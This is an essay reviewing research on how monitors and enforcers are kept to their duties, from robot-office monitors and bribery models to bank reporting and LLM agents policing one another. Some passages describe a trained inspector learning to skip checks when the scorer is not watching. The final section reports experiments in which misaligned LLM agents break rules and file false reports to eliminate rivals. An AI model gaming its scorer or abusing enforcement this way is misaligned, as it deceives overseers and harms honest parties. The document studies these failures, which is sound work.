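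Criado and Such have the monitor infer unseen actions from those it sees, whereas earlier proposals add more monitors or change the norms to fit what the monitors can see. In Criado and Such's example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids them to enter an occupied one. Only some corridors have cameras. One robot starts in office *e* while office *a* is occupied. The monitor does not see the robot's first move, but in the next step a camera records it leaving *a*. The robot must therefore have moved from *e* to *a*, a violation that a monitor considering only observed moves would not detect.

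Full reconstruction searches for combinations of actions that all the unseen agents could have performed together. The time this takes grows exponentially, so Criado and Such also developed an approximate method. It lists the actions each unseen agent could have performed. If an agent has only one possible action, the monitor assumes it happened and uses it to narrow the lists for the others.

The simulations used to test the methods had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. Each ran for 100 steps and was repeated 100 times. The table gives the percentage of violations detected at different levels of camera coverage. A violation counts as identified if the monitor can determine which action broke the norm, and as discovered if it can determine only that the robot must have broken the norm.

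| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | Approximate reconstruction: identified | Approximate reconstruction: discovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was feasible only in small simulations, with at most ten offices and five robots. In those simulations, with cameras in 40% of corridors, full reconstruction detected 68% of violations, the approximate method 67%, and a monitor that used only observed moves 32%. The gap between full reconstruction and the approximate method was larger when Criado and Such generated the actions and norms at random, so that some actions depended on others. In small simulations of this type, where the monitor had a 40% chance of observing each action, full reconstruction detected 56% of violations and the approximate method 45%.

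Criado and Such assume that the monitor always sanctions a violation it detects, so the missed violations in the table are ones that even a loyal enforcer would miss. If the same rates held in the market, reconstructing unseen actions could determine whether the seller delivers on time, which it does only if the chance of a fine is above 62.5%. With 60% coverage, an inspector that used only direct observations would catch 55% of late deliveries, which is too few, while one that also reconstructed unseen actions would catch 71%.

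The market would probably be harder to monitor than the offices. The robots chose their moves at random, so they did not try to avoid the cameras, but a seller that knew which sales the inspector could see might be late only on the others. The method also requires a complete list of what agents can do and what each action changes, which is easier to write for robots in corridors than for programs that strangers wrote. Still, the inspector could infer some events it did not see. If a buyer publishes a translation in round three, the seller must have delivered it by then. That inference would protect a punctual seller from a false complaint.

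### How early prevention has to start

A designer who wants to prevent every late delivery needs software that both observes well and intervenes while the delivery can still be on time, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study this problem using guards. A guard takes the system's history so far and returns the next states it allows, of which there must always be at least one. It enforces a norm perfectly if it allows every course of events that complies with the norm and no others.

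One of their examples has six states:

```
s0 → s1 → s2 → s3      (s3 violates the norm)
s0 → s4 → s5           (s5 repeats forever and complies)
```

States s1 and s2 comply with the norm, but a system that enters s1 cannot avoid s3. The guard therefore has to block s1 while the system is still in s0. A guard that looks three steps ahead detects s3 in time and blocks s1. A guard that looks only two steps ahead allows s1, then detects s3 at the next step and blocks the only way forward, leaving the system stuck.

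In the market, s1 might be the moment when a fully booked translator accepts another order. Accepting an order is normally harmless, and so is working through the queue afterwards, but the new customer's translation is bound to be late. The market's software could prevent this only by refusing the order at the start, because it cannot translate the text itself.

How far ahead a guard must look depends on the system, but Alechina and colleagues show that, for a norm that requires some condition to hold at all times, it never needs to look ahead more steps than the system has states. The designer can also list in advance all the states from which a violation is unavoidable. The guard then needs to look only one step ahead and avoid the states on the list. Computing the list takes time at most proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions between them.

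That is manageable for a small system, but the number of states can grow very quickly. Twenty sellers, each in one of ten situations, have 10²⁰ possible combinations. Alechina and colleagues also assume that the enforcing organisation has a finite model of everything the agents might do, which the designer of an open market is unlikely to have. The translator's queue, for example, may be on a computer that the market cannot inspect.

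Even a guard with unlimited foresight cannot perfectly enforce some norms, as Alechina and colleagues prove. Suppose the seller had to deliver eventually but had no deadline. If the guard forced delivery in a given round, it would rule out a longer delay that the norm allows. If it always allowed another round, the seller could wait forever, which the norm forbids. The guard could enforce the norm imperfectly by setting its own deadline, but the designer might as well put the deadline in the norm.

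### Choosing what to check and how to punish

The designer also has to decide what the inspector should monitor and which sanctions it should impose. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *Enforceable Social Laws*, treat this as a separate problem from choosing the rules. They extend Moshe Tennenholtz's work on stable social laws, which are roughly rules that agents have no incentive to break, by adding the choice of a control system to enforce the rules. Some of these systems use sanctions, and some cannot observe everything. Choosing a control system creates new computational problems.

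If there were twenty kinds of transaction to watch and the inspector had the capacity for only five, the designer could choose among 15,504 combinations. With ten possible sizes of fine, there would be 155,040 control systems to compare. For each one, the designer would need to know whether sellers would still gain from being late. The designer would not have to try them all, but programming the inspector to be loyal does not reduce the number of options.

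The comparison also requires assumptions about the sellers. Grossi and colleagues point out that a fine restricts an agent only if its budget is limited and it needs the money for something else. They use a classification of agents by autonomy to explain why the same sanction can affect agents differently:

| Agent | What it can choose | Likely effect of a sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive | Nothing beyond its response to its surroundings | A block stops it, which gives its developer a reason to redesign it |
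| Plan-autonomous | How to pursue a given goal | A block can easily keep it from its goal |
| Goal-autonomous | Which goals to pursue | It may find another route or another goal |
| Norm-autonomous | Which goals are legitimate under the norms | It may have counted the sanction as a cost before it broke the norm |

Since different developers write the agents, the designer cannot know which types to expect. Some sanctions that work on people may have no effect on agents. Probation, for example, works partly because people take it as a warning, but most programs would not. But if most norm-autonomous agents are written to prefer complying even when it leaves them somewhat worse off, milder sanctions are enough, and the designer could use fines instead of bans.

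By building an internal inspector, the market's designer can be certain only that a fine will follow every violation the inspector detects. The inspector may still miss violations, and the fine may not matter to the seller.

### Training an inspector instead of programming it

Grossi and colleagues' argument is about enforcers that the designer has explicitly programmed, but some duties are hard to program. For example, no short list of rules can determine whether a translation is good enough. The designer might instead train an inspector by giving it many sample cases, scoring its decisions and adjusting it to make high-scoring decisions more likely. A trained inspector is still an internal enforcer, because the designer controls its training. But it may follow different rules from the ones the designer had in mind when choosing the scores.

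There is an argument that training of this kind rewards compliance only where somebody notices violations:

1. Training changes the inspector only through the scores it receives.
2. The inspector loses points for skipping a check only if the scorer notices.
3. If nobody notices, skipping the check scores at least as well as making it, and better if the score also rewards speed.
4. Training therefore favours an inspector that skips a check when the scorer would not notice and makes it when the scorer would.

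The first three steps are hard to dispute, at least for training that uses nothing but scores. The fourth needs another premise, which is that the inspector can tell the two kinds of case apart. Suppose that making a check costs the inspector 1 point, that the scorer reviews 20% of cases, and that the inspector loses 10 points for each skipped check in a reviewed case. Its average score per case depends on its policy:

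| Policy | Average score per case |
| --- | --- |
| Check every case | −1 |
| Check no cases | −0.2 × 10 = −2 |
| Check only the cases that the scorer will review | −0.2 × 1 = −0.2 |

If the inspector can recognise the cases under review, the last policy scores best, and the argument succeeds. If the reviews are random and unpredictable, the inspector cannot follow that policy, and with these numbers, checking every case is better than checking none as long as the scorer reviews more than 10% of cases. The designer can therefore miss some omissions, provided it keeps the inspector from learning which cases will be reviewed. This may be difficult if training uses invented sales that look different from real ones.

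Random reviews don't help when the scorer cannot recognise a mistake. Suppose the scorer does not read Hungarian. It will see nothing wrong if the inspector passes a bad Hungarian translation, but if the inspector fines a seller for a good one, the seller will probably complain. The inspector then loses points for being too strict but not for being too lenient, so training could make it lenient with Hungarian translations however many the scorer reviews. The argument is most convincing in cases like this. The designer could plant translations with known errors so that the scorer could judge the inspector's decisions without reading the language, but the planted errors would have to resemble the ones real sellers make.

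The scorer could also use the idea behind Criado and Such's monitors to infer omissions it did not observe. If the inspector approved a translation without opening the file, it cannot have checked the quality.

An inspector may still carry out checks even where omissions go unnoticed. The argument only identifies which behaviour earns the highest scores, and an inspector may learn something more general than the scores require. For example, one that has learned to check quality in French and German translations might also check Hungarian ones, because it has learned no separate rule for Hungarian. Training discourages this habit if checking loses points, and neither supports nor discourages it if checking doesn't change the score. The designer would have to test the particular inspector to find out whether the habit carries over to unscored cases.

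Programmed inspectors can have this problem too, since a programmer corrects only the bugs that somebody finds. But the programmer can read the rule that the inspector follows. The dialogical constraint for late deliveries has no condition about whether anyone is watching, so a designer can see that it applies equally to watched and unwatched sales. Good test results for a trained inspector are weaker evidence that it treats both alike, because they come only from cases in which someone was checking.

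For the translation market, the designer could combine a trained component that judges the quality of each translation with an ordinary program that imposes a fine whenever the judgement is negative. The step from a detected violation to a fine would then be as reliable as Grossi and colleagues assume, and only the detection would depend on training. The designer would still need someone to review a random sample of the judgements, so the inspector's duty to detect violations would again need a second level of enforcement.

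## When will an outside enforcer do its duty?

If an auditing firm's program inspects the market, the designer cannot rewrite the program when it skips a check, and can only change what it gains and loses by checking and predict how it will respond. Sellers also have to predict what the program will do, because a fine deters them only if they expect the program to impose it.

Boella and van der Torre (2003), in *Norm governed multiagent systems*, proposed a theory of how agents predict whether enforcers will do their duty. Most models treated a normative system as a single authority that imposes obligations, but theirs had several kinds of agent. Ordinary agents have to obey the norms, and "defender" agents have a duty to monitor violations and apply sanctions. An autonomous normative system issues the norms and watches over the defenders. The system can delegate enforcement to the defenders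 if ordinary agents reason about what the defenders will do and the defenders reason about what the system will do.

To predict whether the inspector will check, a seller in the market has to consider whether the inspector expects an audit from the market's operator. If the inspector expects no audits, it may skip its checks, and a seller that works this out can keep the buyer's money without delivering. The delivery and check norms are then still in force, but they no longer affect what anyone does.

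### Enforcement as a change to a game

The agents in that theory reason with rules and not with probabilities. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi and colleagues instead use game trees, whose branches are possible moves and whose end points have payoffs. A norm labels some of the positions as violations. The designer implements the norm by changing the tree, and the paper describes several ways to do so:

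| Method | Change to the game | Example in the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regimentation | Remove the moves that lead to a violation | The software releases the payment only when it has the goods |
| Retarded precondition | Allow a move, but undo it if it turns out badly | The software returns the payment if nothing arrives in three rounds |
| Automatic enforcement | Keep the moves but change the payoffs | A fine leaves the late seller's account without anyone's decision |
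| Enforcer | Add a move by another agent | The inspector decides whether to fine the seller |
| Norm change | Change which positions count as violations | Delivery in the third round now counts as late |

Changing a norm gives some control over its enforcers, because their existing duties depend on what is labelled a violation. If the operator shortens the deadline, an inspector with a duty to fine late sellers has to fine more of them, though nobody has rewritten its duty. Grossi and colleagues use this method to punish a player whatever it does, by labelling both of its possible moves as violations.

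Their main example is a robotic arm that must not move a block while another block is on top of it. Breaking the rule originally gives the arm a payoff of 1, and keeping it gives 0. The designer then adds an enforcer, which can punish or reward the arm after its move. The enforcer has norms of its own and violates them if it rewards a violation or punishes compliance. If the designer also gives the enforcer 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it, the payoffs are as follows, with the arm's first:

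| | Enforcer neglects its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Arm breaks the rule** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Arm keeps the rule** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The enforcer does better by doing its duty, whatever the arm does. Knowing this, the arm does better by keeping the rule, so both comply in the only Nash equilibrium.

This works because the designer assigned the enforcer the right payoffs. In practice, somebody would have to deliver those payoffs, which brings back the regress of enforcers. Every player in these games also sees all earlier moves, but an inspector in the market has to spend effort to find out what a seller did, and the operator has to find out whether the inspector made that effort.

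### What the seller and the inspector expect

Suppose a seller gains 10 by keeping a payment and never delivering. If the inspector checks the sale, it discovers this and fines the seller 40. Each check costs the inspector 3. The operator audits some sales at random, and if it finds one that the inspector did not check, the inspector pays a fine of 20. For simplicity, assume that audits are always accurate and that a fined seller still keeps the 10.

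```
The seller delivers if     chance of a check × 40  ≥  10,   so at least 25%
The inspector checks if    chance of an audit × 20  ≥  3,   so at least 15%
```

Auditing 15% of sales gives the inspector reason to check every sale, though checking a quarter of them would be enough to keep the sellers honest. The designer could instead have the software pick a quarter of the sales at random after the deadline, and require the inspector to check only those. The inspector's average cost would fall from 3 to 0.75 per sale, and the operator would need to audit only 15% of the selected sales, which is less than 4% of all sales.

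At exactly 25% and 15%, neither agent gains or loses by breaking its norm, so a careful designer would set both higher. For example, if the inspector noticed only four in five violations among the sales it checked, it would have to check more than 31% of sales.

The agents act on the rates they expect. An inspector that thinks only 10% of sales are audited expects to lose 2 on average by skipping a check that costs 3, so it skips every check, even if the true rate is 20%. It may correct its estimate after a few fines, but sellers can cheat until then. The operator could prevent the mistake by publishing its audits.

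The operator may also be tempted to cheat. Once the inspector expects audits and checks everything, each audit finds nothing wrong and seems a waste of money. But if the operator quietly stops auditing and the inspector notices, the inspector will stop checking. The operator therefore needs a way to commit to auditing, such as software that selects sales for audit and publishes the results without needing the operator's approval.

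### What a caught seller will pay for silence

According to Grossi and colleagues, Boella and van der Torre argue that enforcers who control each other can end the regress of enforcers, provided they do not cooperate. That is a strong assumption if enforcers can take bribes.

A seller caught by the inspector would pay up to 40 to avoid the fine. If the operator audits 15% of sales and an audit always reveals a bribe, the fine for taking one must be at least 40 ÷ 0.15, or about 267. This is more than 13 times the fine of 20 for neglect, because the inspector saves only 3 by skipping a check but can earn 40 by taking a bribe. If the fine for taking a bribe were also 20, the inspector could still profit from one even if the operator audited every sale.

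An inspector that earns a few units per sale may be unable to pay a fine of 267. The operator could demand a deposit of that size, although this would keep smaller auditing firms out of the market. The operator could also reduce the sellers' fine. If the inspector checks every sale, a fine of 12 is enough to stop sellers from taking 10. A seller would then pay at most 12 for the inspector's silence, so a fine of 80 on the inspector is enough to prevent the bribe.

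But a fine of 12 no longer deters sellers if the inspector checks only a quarter of the sales. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, heavier penalties can make up for less frequent monitoring. Rare checks with heavy fines save effort when enforcers are honest, but heavier fines also give offenders more reason to bribe dishonest enforcers.

An inspector who takes bribes can deter cheating as well as an honest one if the inspector can demand the full 40, because a seller who is caught loses the same amount either way. If the seller can bargain the bribe down to 20, the inspector would have to check half of all sales to deter cheating. Even when the bribe is the full 40, the buyer is left without the goods, the violation never appears in the market's records, and the inspector profits when sellers cheat.

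A reward for reporting violations could compete with the bribe. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, works out how large it must be when a monitor and the wrongdoer can always strike a deal that benefits both:

```
reward − expected loss from being falsely accused  ≥  wrongdoer's fine
```

Suppose the inspector earns 15 for each violation it reports. A report costs the seller 40, so the two are 25 better off together if the inspector stays silent, and any bribe between 15 and 40 benefits both. With a reward of 40, no bribe would benefit both. The reward must be higher if reporting is risky for the inspector. If a supervisor wrongly accuses the inspector after 5% of its reports, and each accusation costs the inspector 20, the reward must be at least 41.

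Strulovici applies this condition to an endless chain in which each monitor investigates the accusation made by the one before. But a monitor can also earn a reward by inventing an accusation. Suppose an investigation uncovers an invented accusation 80% of the time. Even if the next monitor always investigates honestly, the fine for inventing an accusation must be at least 1.25 times the reward to deter it. The next monitor's reward must then be at least as large as that fine, or it will take a bribe to stay silent. Rewards therefore grow by at least a quarter at each level. If the first reward is 40, the reward ten levels up is more than 370.

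Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes fail, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully in an equilibrium without collusion. This result applies when a monitor can be investigated only if it accuses someone. When monitors that report nothing can be investigated too, he must also assume that investigations uncover wrongdoing less than half the time.

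His monitors have no ethical motives, and he takes the result as evidence that institutions depend on ethical behaviour. A market designer can instead end the chain of monitors with a controlled agent. Nobody can bribe a supervisor whose program contains no way to accept money, so the rewards need not keep growing.

A seller might also threaten the inspector instead of paying it. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study a game between a principal, an agent and a monitor, here the operator, a seller and the inspector. If the operator suspends only sellers that the inspector has reported, a suspended seller knows that the inspector reported it. If the operator also suspends some sellers because of its own audits, a suspended seller can't be sure the inspector reported it, so retaliation is harder to target.

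### Paying the inspector for each catch

Rewards might seem to make audits unnecessary. If the operator pays the inspector 15 for each violation it catches and no longer fines it for neglect, the payoffs for one sale, with the seller's first, are:

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seller delivers** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller keeps the payment** | −30, 12 | 10, 0 |

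No cell of this table is stable. If sellers always deliver, checks cost 3 and earn nothing, so the inspector stops checking. Sellers then stop delivering, and checks become profitable again. Economists call such situations inspection games, and Strulovici cites 1960s work on them by Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler.

The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. The inspector earns the bounty only by catching violations. It is willing to check some sales and skip others only if a check earns 3 on average, so sellers must violate the norm 20% of the time (0.2 × 15 = 3). Sellers are willing to mix compliance and violations only if the inspector checks 25% of sales, as before, so three quarters of violations go undetected.

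Changing the payments has some surprising effects:

| Seller's fine | Bounty | Sellers violate the norm in | Inspector checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 15 | 20% of sales | 25% of sales |
| 80 | 15 | 20% of sales | 12.5% of sales |
| 40 | 30 | 10% of sales | 25% of sales |

Doubling the sellers' fine doesn't reduce violations, because the inspector responds by checking half as often. Doubling the bounty halves violations, but no bounty can eliminate them. The fine for neglect avoids this problem because the inspector loses money by skipping a check whether or not the seller delivered.

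With a bounty, the inspector can also earn 15 by accusing a seller without checking. If the operator audits 15% of accusations and always detects the invented ones among them, the fine for inventing one must be at least 100 to remove the expected profit. So the operator still has to pay for audits, which the bounty was supposed to replace.

A bounty large enough to prevent bribes can also make collusion profitable. If the seller pays 40 for a violation and the inspector receives 40 for reporting it, the two together lose nothing and keep the 10 that the seller took from the buyer. They could stage repeated violations and share the profit.

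### Testing the monitor with planned violations

The fine for neglect works only if the operator can tell whether the inspector checked, and often it can't. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who has no time to compare the money in the till with the night's bills and hires Bob to do it. If she pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If the bonus is for reporting no mismatch, he will report that instead, again without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count.

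In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes some money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know whether she has taken any, so he has to count the money to find out which report will earn him his wage.

The market's operator could use test sales, in which a seller under its control deliberately fails to deliver. Suppose it does this in 10% of sales, and all the other sellers deliver. Under Rahman's payment formula, the operator might pay the inspector 36 for reporting a planned violation, 4 for correctly reporting a delivery, and nothing for a wrong report.

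| Inspector's policy | Average earnings per sale, minus the cost of checking |
| --- | --- |
| Check, and report the truth | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 − 3 = 4.2 |
| Report a delivery every time without checking | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Report a violation every time without checking | 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 |

The inspector's best policy is to check, although the operator never observes whether the inspector does so. As with the bounty, violations give the inspector a reason to check, but here the operator plans them and no real buyer loses anything. In Rahman's more formal example, a monitor, Robinson, watches a worker, Friday, and the owner occasionally tells Friday in secret not to work. Rahman shows that some such arrangement is unavoidable, because if Friday always worked, Robinson would have no reason to watch him, and then Friday would have no reason to work.

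The work that Friday doesn't do is part of what the owner loses by monitoring Robinson. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid this loss by asking Friday to do something harmless that Robinson can observe, such as changing the colour of his socks. In the market, the operator might have test sellers attach a harmless mark to a file and require the inspector to report it. A correct report would prove that the inspector had opened the file, but not that it had judged the translation.

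Rahman also uses this idea to stop the regress. The owner can discourage any shortcut by Robinson that would sometimes change his report. A shortcut that never changes the probability of any report, whatever Friday does, still reveals what Friday did, so nobody needs to prevent it. An inspector that found an easier way to verify deliveries and always gave the same answers would still do its job. Rahman proves that, with a finite number of possible actions, the chain of shortcuts upon shortcuts must end.

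The scheme depends on secrecy, which Friday could break by telling Robinson what the owner had asked him to do. Rahman acknowledges that his contracts are vulnerable to collusion, though he notes that this is true of contracts in general. The scheme also requires large payments if tests are rare. With tests in 1% of sales instead of 10%, the payment for reporting a planned violation would have to rise from 36 to about 360 to have the same effect. An operator that cannot pay that much has to run more tests.

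Monitoring also works only for violations the monitor can recognise. In another of Rahman's examples, Friday can play solitaire in a way that looks exactly like work, so monitoring cannot stop him. In the translation market, a seller might secretly use a machine translation that no check can distinguish from the human one it promised.

Rahman lists many organisations that use similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online, workers who judge image quality sometimes receive images whose quality is already known. Police departments have dropped wallets with marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers hand them in, and have set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers ask for protection money.

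Tests of the last kind could lower the fine needed to prevent bribery. The operator's test sellers could offer bribes to the inspector. Since honest sellers never offer any, a small number of testers could account for half of all offers. By the earlier calculation, the fine for accepting a bribe would then need to be only 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80, instead of 267.

### Third parties that the law requires to enforce

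Governments also impose enforcement duties on outsiders, often on companies that don't want them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might be able to prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to penalise employers who hire illegal immigrants.

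These duties have spread widely in the United States. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, describes large companies that must regulate third parties in areas such as environmental protection, employment and discrimination, and that are liable if they fail to enforce the law. These third parties include the independent call centres that banks use and the app developers that technology platforms connect to consumers. According to *The New Gatekeepers*, firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish any violators they find. In the terms used for the market, these are a check norm and a reaction norm. The same article warns that a poorly designed system would give firms broad authority without accountability.

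The market's designer should make the company that processes payments liable for sellers that don't deliver only if fining the sellers is not enough, perhaps because they often disappear before paying. The company must also be able to stop violations, and dishonest sellers must not be able to avoid its checks by switching to a more careless payment company. The checks must cost less than the harm they prevent. In the earlier example, checking a quarter of sales costs 0.75 per sale and can prevent a loss of 10, but if only one seller in fifty were tempted to cheat, the checks could cost more than they save. If the company would lose its customers by letting sellers cheat them, it may already enforce the norm without being liable.

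### When heavy fines produce useless reports

One of the best-studied duties of this kind requires banks to watch their customers' transactions and report any that might be money laundering. In the United States, banks have filed "suspicious activity reports" since 1996. The law is vague about what counts as suspicious so that launderers can't plan around a fixed rule. A bank may be fined for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

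Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, uses a mathematical model to show that a fine of this kind can be too high as well as too low. In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering, and then decide whether to report it. The bank cannot report a transaction it has not examined, because the form requires details. The government investigates, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

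For example, suppose one transaction in ten is laundering. An examination costs the bank 3 and gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and each report costs 1. The government uncovers half of all unreported laundering. The bank's average cost per transaction then depends on the fine:

| Fine | Examine nothing | Report only suspicious transactions | Report everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
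| 50 | **2.50** | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 5.00 | **3.68** | 4.00 |
| 200 | 10.00 | 4.18 | **4.00** |

With a fine of 50, the bank prefers to risk the fine and examine nothing. With a fine of 100, it examines every transaction and reports the suspicious ones. Out of 100 transactions, it reports 18 on average, and 9 of those are laundering. With a fine of 200, it reports all 100, of which 10 are laundering. Compared with a fine of 100, the government receives one more report of laundering and 81 more reports of innocent transactions, and the reports no longer help it decide which transactions to investigate.

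Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In his model, reporting everything leads to no more prosecutions than reporting nothing, and it leaves society worse off because the banks have paid for all the examinations and reports.

In the example, fines between about 71 and 164 make the bank report only suspicious transactions. If reporting cost nothing, no such range would exist, because the bank could protect itself by reporting everything. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report. A fee of 1 would raise the cost of a report to 2 and widen the range to between 75 and 328. He adds that the government could return the money to the banking industry, since the fee is only meant to make banks more selective.

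The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. A government more worried about laundering investigates more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be fined. If the government in the example uncovered all unreported laundering, the range would drop to between about 35 and 82. A fine of 100, which worked well before, would now make the bank report everything. Takáts therefore thinks the increase in fines under the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, may have been a mistake.

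He compares the model with American data up to 2004. Fines and restitution payments for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions rose until 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the agency that receives the reports worried that financial institutions were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct they reported was suspicious.

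The model predicts this pattern, but these figures are weak evidence that fines caused it. They are national totals for a few years, and prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as staff being moved to terrorism cases after 2001. The volume of laundering is also very uncertain. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions for debate.

A later study had better data and found no such effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, examined inspections of Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. They compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, mainly when the authorities took action after the inspection. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased.

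The two findings are compatible. In Takáts's model, stronger pressure on a bank that examines too little also produces more useful reports, and the Italian banks may have been examining too little. Gara and colleagues treated all actions after an inspection alike, from a letter of reprimand to a fine, so their results cannot show what very heavy fines would do. The results do show that stricter oversight need not flood the authorities with worthless reports. In 2022, however, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still called excessive reporting a crucial shortcoming that anti-money-laundering systems have to address.

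Unlike fines for missed cases, inspections also let the authorities look at how a bank works. Gara and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro in which adding a supervisor who assesses the bank's effort lowers the best level of fines. They also describe Unger and van Waarden's comparison of reforms in two countries. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on education, but only more numerous in the United States, which relied on harsh sanctions.

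### Neglect and excess

The market's inspector could also enforce too much. Suppose it has to judge the quality of translations, of which 20% are bad. A careful check costs 3 and is always right, and the operator audits 15% of the inspector's decisions. If the operator fines the inspector only for passing bad translations, the inspector can avoid both the fines and the cost of checking by fining every seller, so raising the inspector's fine would not help.

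The operator therefore also has to penalise fines on sellers whose translations were good. It can calculate how large each penalty must be to make checking at least as attractive as the two lazy policies:

```
Pass everything unread:   0.15 × 0.2 × penalty for passing a bad translation  ≥  3
                          so this penalty must be at least 100

Fine everyone unread:     0.15 × 0.8 × penalty for fining a good translation  ≥  3
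                          so this penalty must be at least 25
```

The penalty for wrongly fining a seller can be smaller than the penalty for missing a bad translation. Good translations are more common than bad ones, so an inspector that fines everyone incurs the smaller penalty more often. When a check leaves the inspector in doubt, its decision depends on the ratio between the two penalties. If the penalty is 100 for missing a bad translation and 25 for a wrongful fine, the inspector does better to fine the seller whenever it thinks the chance of a bad translation is above 20%. If both penalties were 100, that threshold would be 50%.

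Rahman's payments also discourage both errors, because a monitor that always reports a violation loses its pay whenever there was none. The operator would have to test the monitor with both good and bad translations, and make both hard to recognise.

Wrongful fines harm honest sellers and also weaken the delivery norm, because a seller that might be fined even if it delivers has less to gain by delivering. If a seller gains 10 by keeping the payment without delivering and the fine is 40, delivering is at least as profitable only if cheating raises the chance of a fine by at least 25 percentage points. If an inspector fines 60% of the sellers that cheat and 40% of those that deliver, cheating raises that chance by only 20 points, so sellers still do better to keep the money.

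## What happens when language models police one another?

Fines and rewards keep an outside inspector to its duty only if the inspector responds to them as the designer expects. Many agents that might enter an open market run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and the designer may not be able to predict their behavior from a table of payoffs. Researchers have therefore put groups of these agents into simulated markets and games where they can report or punish each other. An agent may enforce norms this way because its instructions tell it to or because it expects to gain. The designer needs to know the reason, because an agent that enforces for gain may stop, or pick the wrong targets, when the gains change.

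In an earlier type of experiment, agents learned to enforce norms by trial and error, from rewards alone. Köster and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents to gather berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. Under a taboo, eating that berry marked an agent, and the others earned a reward for punishing marked agents. The agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped further because it gave them more practice at enforcing. Agents that run on language models can instead read a rule in plain English and act on it immediately, so researchers in later experiments can tell an agent to enforce, reward it for enforcing, or do neither.

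### A market where anyone can report a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built three simulated settings in which agents compete and can report each other for breaking norms:

| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Task in each round** | Write a social media post that advertises a product | Answer the same request as one rival | Catch up to 100 fish from a shared lake |
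| **Reward** | Votes from 64 simulated users | 1 for winning the votes of five simulated users | The number of fish caught |
| **Agents** | 16, 32 or 64 | 16, 32 or 64 | 4 to 20 |
| **Source of the norms** | Meta's advertising policies | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each run lasted 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt repeated the main experiments with eight random seeds. Every agent received the norms in its instructions. They meant half of the agents to be compliant and used two methods to make the other half non-compliant.

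One way was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case bad advice and insecure code. The examples had nothing to do with the three settings or with reporting, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The compliant agents in these runs had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code.

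The other way was to give agents hostile instructions. The mildest version told them to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but didn't mention reports. A second version hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and a third told them outright to do so. The compliant agents in these runs had friendly instructions that asked them to report any violations they saw.

The instructions described reporting violations as optional, but also as "every agent's responsibility". This is at most a weak enforcement obligation, because an agent that ignored a violation faced no consequence. Under the first mechanism Ye and Steinhardt tested, any report immediately removed the reported agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the run. Agents faced no penalty for false reports, and the system did not tell the other agents who had made them.

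### What the agents did with their reports

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms much more often than the compliant agents, for example by inventing product features or customer endorsements. They also reported innocent rivals, and in the marketing and chatbot settings most of their reports were false. One marketing agent decided to report another because their products competed and "it's always good to eliminate competition".

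Ye and Steinhardt score a mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removes with the share of compliant agents it removes throughout a run. Removing agents at random scores 1. A mechanism would score 2 if the share of violators it had removed was always twice the share of compliant agents. With fine-tuned agents, the first mechanism scored 1.33 in marketing and 1.10 with chatbots, so it removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators.

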